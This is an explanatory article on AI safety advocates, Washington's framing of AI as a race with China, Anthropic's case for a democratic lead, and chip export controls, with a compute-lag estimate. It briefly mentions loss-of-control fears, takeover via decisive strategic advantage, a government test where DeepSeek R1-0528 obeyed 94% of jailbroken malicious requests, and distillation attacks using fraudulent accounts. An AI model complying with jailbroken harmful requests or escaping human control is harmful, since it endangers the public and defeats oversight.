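# AI safety advocates and the framing of AI as a race with China in Washington

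## Who the AI safety advocates are and what the China-race framing claims

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose stated main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Some fear misuse, such as AI-designed weapons. Many fear loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct them. Since about 2019, advocates have taken part in Washington's arguments over AI and China by backing limits on chip sales, writing essays that urge democracies to stay ahead, funding fellows and think tanks, and testifying to Congress. Over roughly the same years, the idea took hold in Washington that the United States is in a race with China for advanced AI and must win it. Safety advocates disagree about whether that idea has helped them.

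The race is usually a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, AI that matches the most competent humans, and reserves "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that. It cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many estimates since then have given earlier dates, and a few people think AGI already exists.

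### Funders, think tanks, developers and campaigners

The main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists give priority to AI risk.

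Some of that money went to think tanks and fellowships. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the RAND Corporation, and the Horizon Fellowship, which places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer, an AI news publication, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. Not everyone the money supports is a safety advocate. Some Horizon fellows have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and Horizon says it takes no policy positions.

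It is hard to decide whether AI developers count as safety advocates. Researchers who left OpenAI, alarmed by its pace, founded Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, regularly warns of catastrophic risk, but he also sells AI models. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says he thinks many of the safety views are "very genuinely held", but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Many of those rivals are Chinese firms that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A Mozilla estimate of September 2026 put the best open-weight models only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. A rule that slows Chinese laboratories may therefore improve safety and also protect American developers' revenue, so nobody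 can tell from the policy alone why a company supports it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in fifteen months. It seems fair to count Anthropic as an advocate, while keeping its commercial interest in mind whenever its advice would also hurt a competitor, but OpenAI has a weaker claim to be called one.

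Most of the campaigners and academics do not sell AI models. The best-known campaigner, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, as quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. The academics include Rendall and his co-authors, who study the dangers of racing. Not all critics of AI are safety advocates. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev distinguish those who stress existential risk from accelerationists, who want AI development unleashed, and from critical scholars, who concentrate on AI's current harms.

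AI safety advocates hold no common position on China. In July 2026, Anthropic urged tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium would bind American and Chinese laboratories equally. AI policy specialists also disagree about whether chip controls count as safety work. Zilan Qian argues that calling them safety work damages the cause of safety in China, while Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that they are safety work and that people explain them badly.

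Outsiders tend to overlook these differences and accuse advocates of opposite things. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses the movement of pushing a hawkish agenda on the White House. From the right, Erwin's *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race* likens its members to hippies who wanted to destroy America's own nuclear weapons. Each charge fits only some advocates.

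### Four claims inside the race framing

The race framing is the claim that the United States and China are competing for advanced AI, that the winner gains a lasting advantage, and that US policy should be judged by whether it helps the US win. President Trump's version, which The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) dates to 13 September 2026, is "whoever wins AI, wins". Spelled out, it comes to four claims:

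1. China is trying to reach AGI first.
2. China could succeed.
3. The first country to arrive gains a lasting advantage.
4. US policy should therefore put winning first.

People who study China closely often say it is not trying to build AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*) that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal and want AI as a general-purpose technology. The heads of several Chinese AI companies do talk about AGI, so the firms' goals may differ from the state's.

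China could succeed without a national plan if its companies did, and a plan might not be enough if China lacked the chips. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched its leading American rivals. A White House official accused the company of obtaining the chips for it illegally, but China's government has disputed this.

The race argument depends mainly on the claim about lasting advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning behind that claim as the dominance doctrine. In this account, AI systems at some point can do most of the work of AI research. Progress then speeds up because it no longer depends on human experts, and the leading country pulls ahead at a growing rate, so rivals cannot close even a small initial gap. That country next applies its AI to weapons, missile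 defence and cyberattack, until it can disable its rivals' forces at low cost and with little risk. The field calls this end point decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals permanently.

Every step in that chain is a forecast. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts think that spying would make any lead short-lived. The chain also depends on the leading country keeping control of what it has built. Amadori and colleagues say this is where the dominance doctrine differs from the extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect much the same speed and power but conclude that humanity will lose control. This overlap is awkward for safety advocates, because persuading an official that superintelligence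 is near and overwhelmingly powerful also gives that official most of the case for building it first.

The conclusion that policy should put winning first does not follow from the other three claims. It needs a further premise, that racing does not itself bring on something worse than losing. Because the claims come apart in this way, people combine them differently:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, circulated widely in Washington, accepts all four, though the first is for him a prediction that the Chinese Communist Party will wake up to AGI. He thinks a lead would also buy time for safety work.
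- Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, and treat a decisive advantage as possible. They take that possibility as a reason against a race, since at most one country can win and it need not be the United States, the fear of losing could start a war, and haste makes loss of control more likely.
- Some Trump officials keep the conclusion and drop the reasoning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", while David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.
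- Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, takes the rivalry as given, since he thinks China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. He nevertheless wants both countries to slow down, and would use the threat of trade restrictions to get there.

### Why chips became the lever

Developers build advanced AI by feeding very large amounts of data through very large numbers of specialised chips. These chips and the time spent running them are known as compute, and for about a decade more compute has steadily led to better systems. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI can withhold little besides chips. Ideas spread through published papers and engineers change jobs, but chips are physical goods that cross borders, and only a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, can design or make the best ones.

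US chip export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In autumn 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech that tied advanced computing to national security. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats the speech as groundwork for the broad controls that followed in October. Washington tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. The Washington Examiner reports that many effective altruists support such controls because China concentrates on military uses of AI and lacks guardrails on research.

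The US export controls on AI chips have gaps. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, had made for the Chinese market to comply with the US rules. Prosecutors have since pursued several smuggling cases, and members of Congress complain that Chinese firms rent restricted chips in other countries. The controls still seem to hurt Chinese AI companies. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem was chip bans, never money. He would say so if he wanted the bans lifted, but he would have had little reason to want that if they were not hurting his company.

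The case for denying China chips also depends on which of the four claims an official believes. It is urgent to someone who thinks the first to reach AGI gains permanent dominance, but looks like lost business to someone who thinks winning means selling American technology to the world. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to build its own, and the Trump administration now permits some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence.

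### How caution can gain or lose

The framing can help safety advocates by getting officials to listen. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington. Scholars of security politics use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. The warning that AI systems may one day escape control is abstract, and acting on it would mean restraining American companies. Warning that a rival may build such systems first fits the work security agencies already do. The October 2022 export controls, which many safety advocates supported, were adopted as a China measure.

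The same framing can also make any safeguard look like a concession. If the country that arrives second loses everything, then any delay from a testing requirement or a reporting rule helps Beijing. A website paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz came close to this argument in opposing California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. It warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the phrase "deregulation sacrifice" for the result of this framing.

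Both effects appeared at a September 2025 event that Axios covered in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Amodei used the rivalry to argue for a restriction on chip companies, saying that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, used it to argue against restrictions on AI companies like Amodei's, saying that the United States must put beating China ahead of efforts to regulate AI.

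Two things complicate the charge that safety advocates brought the race framing on themselves. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the people invoking an arms race with China since the mid-2010s have mainly had industry motives and have used it to resist regulation. Some safety researchers also saw the danger coming. In 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* examined how talk of a race might itself encourage corner-cutting on safety and raise the risk of conflict. There is also disagreement about whether safety rules would hurt America's position in the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect is so small that "even the sign is uncertain".

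### Main events, 2017 to 2026

It is unclear whether the China framing led policymakers to consider arguments for caution, or whether officials and companies used the framing to argue against caution once it had entered security policy.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and, by Transformer's account, American fears of losing an AI race begin.
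- 2021: The National Security Commission on AI, under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, calls for more federal AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposes broad chip export controls on China.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
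- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek releases R1.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" in the title and, as the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* counts them, more than 90 federal actions.
- September 2026: Amodei calls on US laboratories to pace the frontier, and both Washington and Beijing reject the idea, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.
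- Later that month: Trump and Xi Jinping agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it.

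## The case that a democratic lead makes AI safer

Some safety advocates agree that racing is dangerous but still want the United States to be far ahead. They reason that a country with a rival close behind will not stop to test its AI systems, but one with a lead of a year or two might. Dario Amodei has made this case at the greatest length, in four essays and an interview between October 2024 and June 2026, and his company, Anthropic, published its own version in May 2026. The case addresses two fears: that an authoritarian government will use powerful AI to repress its people and dominate other countries, and that hurried developers will lose control of what they build. Amodei's essays began with the fear of authoritarian power and added the argument about safety later.

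### The entente strategy

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poverty. He expected those benefits to follow from the technology almost by themselves. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy in the same way, and he worried that better surveillance and propaganda might favour autocrats. He concluded that democracies would have to secure a good outcome through policy.

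Amodei's "current guess" at the right policy was what he called an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up its own systems quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use the resulting advantage to build military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot would be a share of AI's benefits, offered to any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits. He called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

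Amodei credited the entente's name, and roughly its strategy, to a forthcoming RAND paper. He gave two reasons for wanting democracies ahead: so that authoritarian states could not overpower them, and so that democracies could prevent human rights abuses inside those states. Neither reason concerns losing control of AI. The plan also includes "scaling quickly", so the entente as he first described it would speed up AI. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the only winners of an AGI race between the United States and China would be machines.

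Three months later DeepSeek released its R1 model, and many commentators concluded that American chip controls had failed. Amodei argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The cost of training a model of any given ability falls every year, he wrote, but companies spend the savings on more capable models, so they need at least as many chips as before. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. What happened after that, he argued, would depend on whether China could get the chips.

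If China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar". Amodei doubted that such a world would stay balanced, because China could probably direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and had a large industrial base. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have these systems, at least for a while, and under the dominance doctrine that temporary lead might become a lasting one. He added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the scientific and medical benefits of AI. His argument still did not address safety.

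### Spending the lead

In February 2025, Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, asked Amodei how he had come to his view of export controls when the AI safety community, Amodei included, had warned for years about racing. "The two things aren't really opposed," Amodei answered. He was worried about a close race. If the United States and China are evenly matched at every stage, he said, each has strong economic and military reasons to push on, and only very strong evidence of danger would stop them. He saw the same pressure on American lawmakers. Opponents of AI bills had said that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct".

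He then looked for a way to keep the lead while taking care over safety. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work, though he thought some acceleration was necessary. Holding the rival back with export controls widens the gap without reducing that time. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that lead making sure its own systems are safe and still be ahead.

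Amodei hedged this argument, which treats a lead as a buffer, more than people who repeat it usually do. He said the plan "may be futile" and involved "real trade-offs". He thought a lead of more than two years was not feasible. Keeping Chinese spies from stealing the best models for even that long would be hard, and American companies would need help from government counterintelligence services and from AI models that were good at cybersecurity.

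Amodei also explained why he did not rely on a treaty. A legislature can require all Western companies to take the same precautions, so that none loses by being careful, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. He thought talks with China were worth trying and imagined that treaties might make things 10% safer. He said anything more would take compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, and he told people who wanted a pause that finding such evidence should be their "number one task".

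Amodei's concession about legislation is a damaging one for a safety advocate to make. If the China argument against American safety rules is sound whenever the gap is small, the rules have to wait until the United States has a large lead, and opponents can delay them just by claiming that the gap is closing. Opponents of California's SB 1047 had already used the China argument in 2024, while American laboratories were ahead. Amodei did not want the rules to wait, and Anthropic went on to support laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures.

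Amodei made the buffer argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he was blunter about how little slowing down he expected. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. He thought "a slight moderation" was possible. Democracies would deny autocracies chips for a few years and use the resulting buffer to build more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably.

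### The four premises

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, makes the full argument by comparing two imagined futures. In one, Washington and its allies have tightened chip controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match the breakthrough models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, loopholes in the controls have stayed open and Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind. Anthropic needs four premises to show that the first future is safer.

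**Powerful AI can automate repression.** A ruler who wants to watch, censor and arrest people needs others to do the work, and there are limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. AI would remove those limits. Amodei imagined drone swarms that follow every citizen, systems that read all electronic communications and detect disloyalty as it forms, and personal AI companions that shape their users' opinions over years. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, China, where security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities.

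Xinjiang is good evidence that the Chinese state would use AI for repression, but it is harder to show that an American lead would stop it. Amodei accepts that several powers with powerful AI might balance one another while each still represses its own population. A lead of a year or two would delay automated repression in China and might limit Beijing's ability to export it. The lead would prevent that repression only if China never got powerful AI or if Beijing eventually accepted the entente's bargain.

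Anthropic argues that if Chinese models were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

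These numbers support the view that safeguards would be weaker if today's Chinese laboratories led. They do not show whether a close Chinese rival makes American laboratories careless, as the premise claims. American laboratories also compete with one another, and would still do so if their nearest Chinese rival were two years behind. Amodei answers that ordinary law can govern competition among companies in democracies. But in January 2026 he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both the export controls and the "judicious" regulation he was asking for.

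A lead of 12 to 24 months would leave time to develop AI carefully, but that figure is a target. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the actual American lead as "at least several months", and Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models was about four months. The six months that Amodei wanted to spend on safety would use up a lead that short.

Anthropic thinks the gap can grow because Chinese laboratories keep up largely by getting round American restrictions. It says they smuggle chips, use restricted chips in data centres abroad, and carry out "distillation attacks", in which they collect a rival model's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts and use them to train their own models. If Washington closed these routes, the American advantage in compute would compound, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms. Models that help with the research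 would speed up this process. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The paper gives much less detail on how anyone would use the time. In the good scenario, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI, but no laboratory slows down, and the lead is still growing. Anthropic asked policymakers to close the loopholes in chip controls, to deter distillation attacks and restrict access to American models, and to promote exports of American AI. None of these measures would require an American company to use any of its lead for safety.

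Anthropic supports safety discussions with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to be productive while the United States has a large lead in AI capabilities. The argument is that a government that cannot catch up soon has more reason to bargain, and that the leader has technology to offer it. Amodei told Schneider that he hoped the United States would lead in setting up any international regime for AI and negotiate "from a place of strength", because a weak negotiator might be dominated.

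But in the same interview he said that American delegations had tried to discuss AI safety with China and, as he understood it, had found little interest. Those visits took place when the American lead was, if anything, larger than it is now. Salib argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. This also counts against the premise, because China may see a lead big enough to give Washington leverage as permanent.

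### What changed by mid-2026

Amodei's tone hardened. In 2024 he offered a guess about democracies in general. In January 2026 he wrote of an "existential imperative" to prevent the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead, and compared selling it chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic's requests grew more detailed. In January 2025 Amodei wanted a ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still legally sell to China. In May 2026 the company also wanted to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on the tools and maintenance that China's chipmakers depend on, and have Congress clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, made the company's case in testimony to Congress.

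Anthropic moved closer to the Trump administration on AI exports. In January 2026 Amodei mocked the idea that America "wins" by spreading its technology around the world, but in May Anthropic asked the administration to keep promoting American AI abroad. The positions are compatible, because Amodei was attacking chip sales to China and Anthropic was talking about other countries. Still, the May request resembles David Sacks's definition of winning, which is a world that runs on American technology.

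Anthropic objected in the same paper to calling the competition a "race", because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It preferred to describe an ongoing contest over who shapes the rules and values of an AI-enabled future. But elsewhere in the paper it called the competition "in large part a race for compute", and it ended by supporting those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028".

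The objection still has some substance, since a contest without a finish line is hard to reconcile with the claim that the first country to reach AGI dominates permanently. But it also weakens the buffer argument. If the contest never ends, the leader can never safely relax, and if it spends six months on caution in 2027, a rival gains six months in a competition still going on in 2030.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, supplied much of what the May paper had left out. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far pushed for transparency laws, chip controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. These were "not enough", he wrote, but had "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Amodei thought its release to selected partners in April had made the danger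 plain, and that more was now possible as a result.

Amodei now wanted binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain level of compute for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could then block a model's release. Under rules like these, a lead could make AI safer, because American laboratories would have to use the extra time to address these risks. In September he went further and called on the laboratories to pace the development of frontier models.

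The June essay also changed the entente. The coalition would begin with democracies but admit any country willing to meet its standards, and ideally include the whole world. Members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and coordinate their safety rules. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. Amodei backed two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter chip controls. He still saw the stakes as high, writing that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

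The condition about safeguards at home is relevant to a criticism from the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, which complained that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and that he is handing a terrible power to the American military under President Trump. Amodei had partly anticipated this in January, when he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and admitted that the safeguards against such abuse were eroding in some democracies. The safety case depends on the leading country restraining itself, and being a democracy does not guarantee that it will.

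### OpenAI's version, and the seller's interest

OpenAI uses similar language for different purposes. In July 2024, three months before Amodei described the entente, Sam Altman argued in the Washington Post that a democratic vision of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that American-led, democratic AI had to beat the Chinese Communist Party's version, and asked for relief from state AI laws. OpenAI treated the need to lead as a reason to regulate less, whereas Amodei wants the lead because it would allow more caution. A senator who hears only that democracies must stay ahead cannot tell which approach he is being asked to support.

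Amodei also sells the product that would be in the lead. Michael Froman, interviewing him for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, put to him the cynic's view that Anthropic's talk of a mission is all marketing. Anthropic's requests in May for chip controls, action against distillation and export promotion would all help its business. Action against distillation would protect its models from copying, and export promotion would help it sell them abroad. Amodei partly acknowledges the problem. In January he listed AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power, though he found this "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one, and he wanted the public and governments to watch them closely.

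Anthropic's defenders reply that it has lost customers because of its hard line on China. In September 2025 the company stopped serving businesses that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate, and in February 2026 Amodei said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Nobody has compared that figure, which is the company's own, with what Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese rivals. The loss also came from Anthropic's decision about whom to serve, not from chip controls, which reduce Nvidia's sales and may leave more chips for American buyers such as Anthropic.

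Amodei has also said that people warned him that disagreeing with the government could bring unfavourable treatment. But he reported that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been disagreeing, which suggests that speaking out has not hurt the company much. The June proposal is better evidence of sincerity, because a government with the power to block unsafe models could block Anthropic's. Amodei wrote that the company intended to put substantial money behind the proposal.

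## The case for chip export controls as a safety measure

Amodei's point that chip controls widen the American lead without speeding up American labs also appeals to many safety advocates who think any race to AGI is a mistake. A ban on chip sales slows one competitor and might also delay powerful AI.

This reasoning is weaker when chips are scarce, because a chip that China cannot buy goes to someone else. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes faster technological progress, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that Nvidia's older Hopper chips need much of the same memory and packaging capacity as its newer Blackwell chips, which American companies want. If supply is short, not making Hoppers for China leaves more Blackwells for the United States and its allies. The institute considers this a benefit, but an advocate who wants the whole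 field to slow down should see it as a drawback.

### Reasons with and without a race

The oldest safety argument for limiting compute was about misuse by anyone, not China in particular. The Cairo Review traces it to writers on AI risk such as Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, whose 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* highlighted compute as a key factor. If only a few organisations can afford to build the most powerful systems, there is less chance that one will be careless, and governments have fewer to watch. The argument is stronger when developers release open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards.

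This argument would also justify limiting American laboratories, which export controls do not do. The Institute for Progress expects a large compute advantage to let the United States host more frontier companies. Controls may also reduce the number of Chinese developers without making them safer. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas predicts that Beijing will respond to scarcity by pooling its chips so that at least one laboratory can keep up. A single national laboratory might be easier to negotiate with than a dozen companies, but it would also be closer to the state.

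Another argument is that chip controls could help governments verify a future agreement to limit AI. Inspectors would need something to count, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to safety advocates, says that tags recording where chips are and how people use them would be a key technology for monitoring an international pause. This argument doesn't depend on the US and China being in a race, but it does assume that they might one day agree to stop.

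Chips are harder to count in practice. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that the chips China has bought, smuggled, made or rented are equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The range was fairly narrow for legal purchases (395,000 to 570,000) but much wider for smuggled chips (193,500 to 1.35 million) and for chips that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres (600,000 to 1.8 million).

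Controls can make verification harder by pushing buyers from trade that outsiders can see into hidden trade. Tags on American chips would also miss the chips that China makes itself, which are about a third of ChinaTalk's total.

The military argument assumes a rivalry between the two countries but not a race to AGI, so it would justify controls even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Anthropic says that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The Cairo Review replies that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Both could be right, since an army can use a model that a civilian company built for other customers. Because the army can keep using that model after the chip supply stops, controls do more to limit the development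 of new models and the number of copies China can run at once.

Amodei's argument about buying time depends most on the race framing, and it holds only if very powerful AI is near enough for a year or two to matter. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* discusses a January 2026 article in which Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman say that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or plateau. Someone who expects a plateau could still support controls for military reasons, or to prepare for a treaty, but would have little reason to care about a lead of a few months.

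### How much time a compute gap buys

A rough estimate needs only two numbers. Let R be the American advantage in compute, so that R = 11 means 11 times as much as China. Let g be the yearly growth in *effective compute*, which is the amount of computing that goes into the best models multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If g is the same in both countries, China reaches today's American level when its own effective compute has grown R-fold. That takes L years, where g^L = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

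lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

For R, Anthropic cites a study estimating that America will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions. For g, *Trends in AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives fivefold yearly growth in the compute used to train frontier language models, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The lag is then ln 11 / ln 5, or about 1.5 years, and ranges from 1.3 to 1.7 years across that interval.

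Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, which is a common estimate of past progress, then g is 5 × 3 = 15 and the lag falls to 2.40 / 2.71, or about 0.9 years. The table gives the same calculation for other compute ratios.

| American compute advantage | Where the ratio comes from | Lag if only training compute grows | Lag if efficiency also triples each year |
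|---|---|---|---|
| 21-fold | Institute for Progress, low estimate for chips made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 23 months | 13 months |
| 11-fold | Anthropic, with tighter controls | 18 months | 11 months |
| About 6-fold | ChinaTalk's count for China, against the rest of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents | 13 months | 8 months |
| 1.2-fold | Institute for Progress, worst case for chips made in 2026, with unlimited H200 sales | About 1 month | Under 1 month |

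The sixfold figure overstates the US lead because it counts every chip outside China's reach as American. The Institute for Progress compares only chips made in a single year, so its ratios show where the gap is heading, not its current size.

The calculation also assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to their best models and use equally good methods. Harithas thinks China can already assemble clusters of about 100,000 chips, enough to match the largest American training runs at the time he wrote, even though it has far fewer chips overall. That would shorten the lag, but he expects this approach to fail later, when one frontier model may need millions of chips.

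Other evidence suggests a longer lag. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research rather than for training or running its public models. If Anthropic is right that an advantage in compute compounds through research, effective compute grows faster in the country with more chips.

Efficiency is the least certain input. The online post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, with compute still growing fivefold a year, an 11-fold compute advantage would give a lead of only about five months. A commenter objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers made up for poor efficiency with enormous amounts of compute.

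The gaps measured between American and Chinese models in 2026 are mostly shorter than the 11-fold calculation implies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a US government test from April 2026, put that Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models from any country have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed, but warns of growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks.

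The eight-month figure in the table's sixfold row is close to these measurements. The match may be luck, since different assumptions would give a different number. Other factors could also explain a short gap, including distillation of American models. The measurements also do not show how much of the gap the controls caused, since nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited American chips.

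Under this formula, a given compute advantage lasts for less time when AI improves faster. If AI systems took over much of AI research and g rose to 100, an 11-fold advantage would last about six months. Controls would then provide the least time for safety work when advocates most want it, unless the compute advantage was also growing.

### Campaigns since October 2022

After the Biden administration imposed the broad controls, their supporters worked to keep them and close the gaps. Jason Matheny of RAND told an internal meeting in October 2023 that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House science office to keep strict chip controls and build up the government's ability to test models for national security risks.

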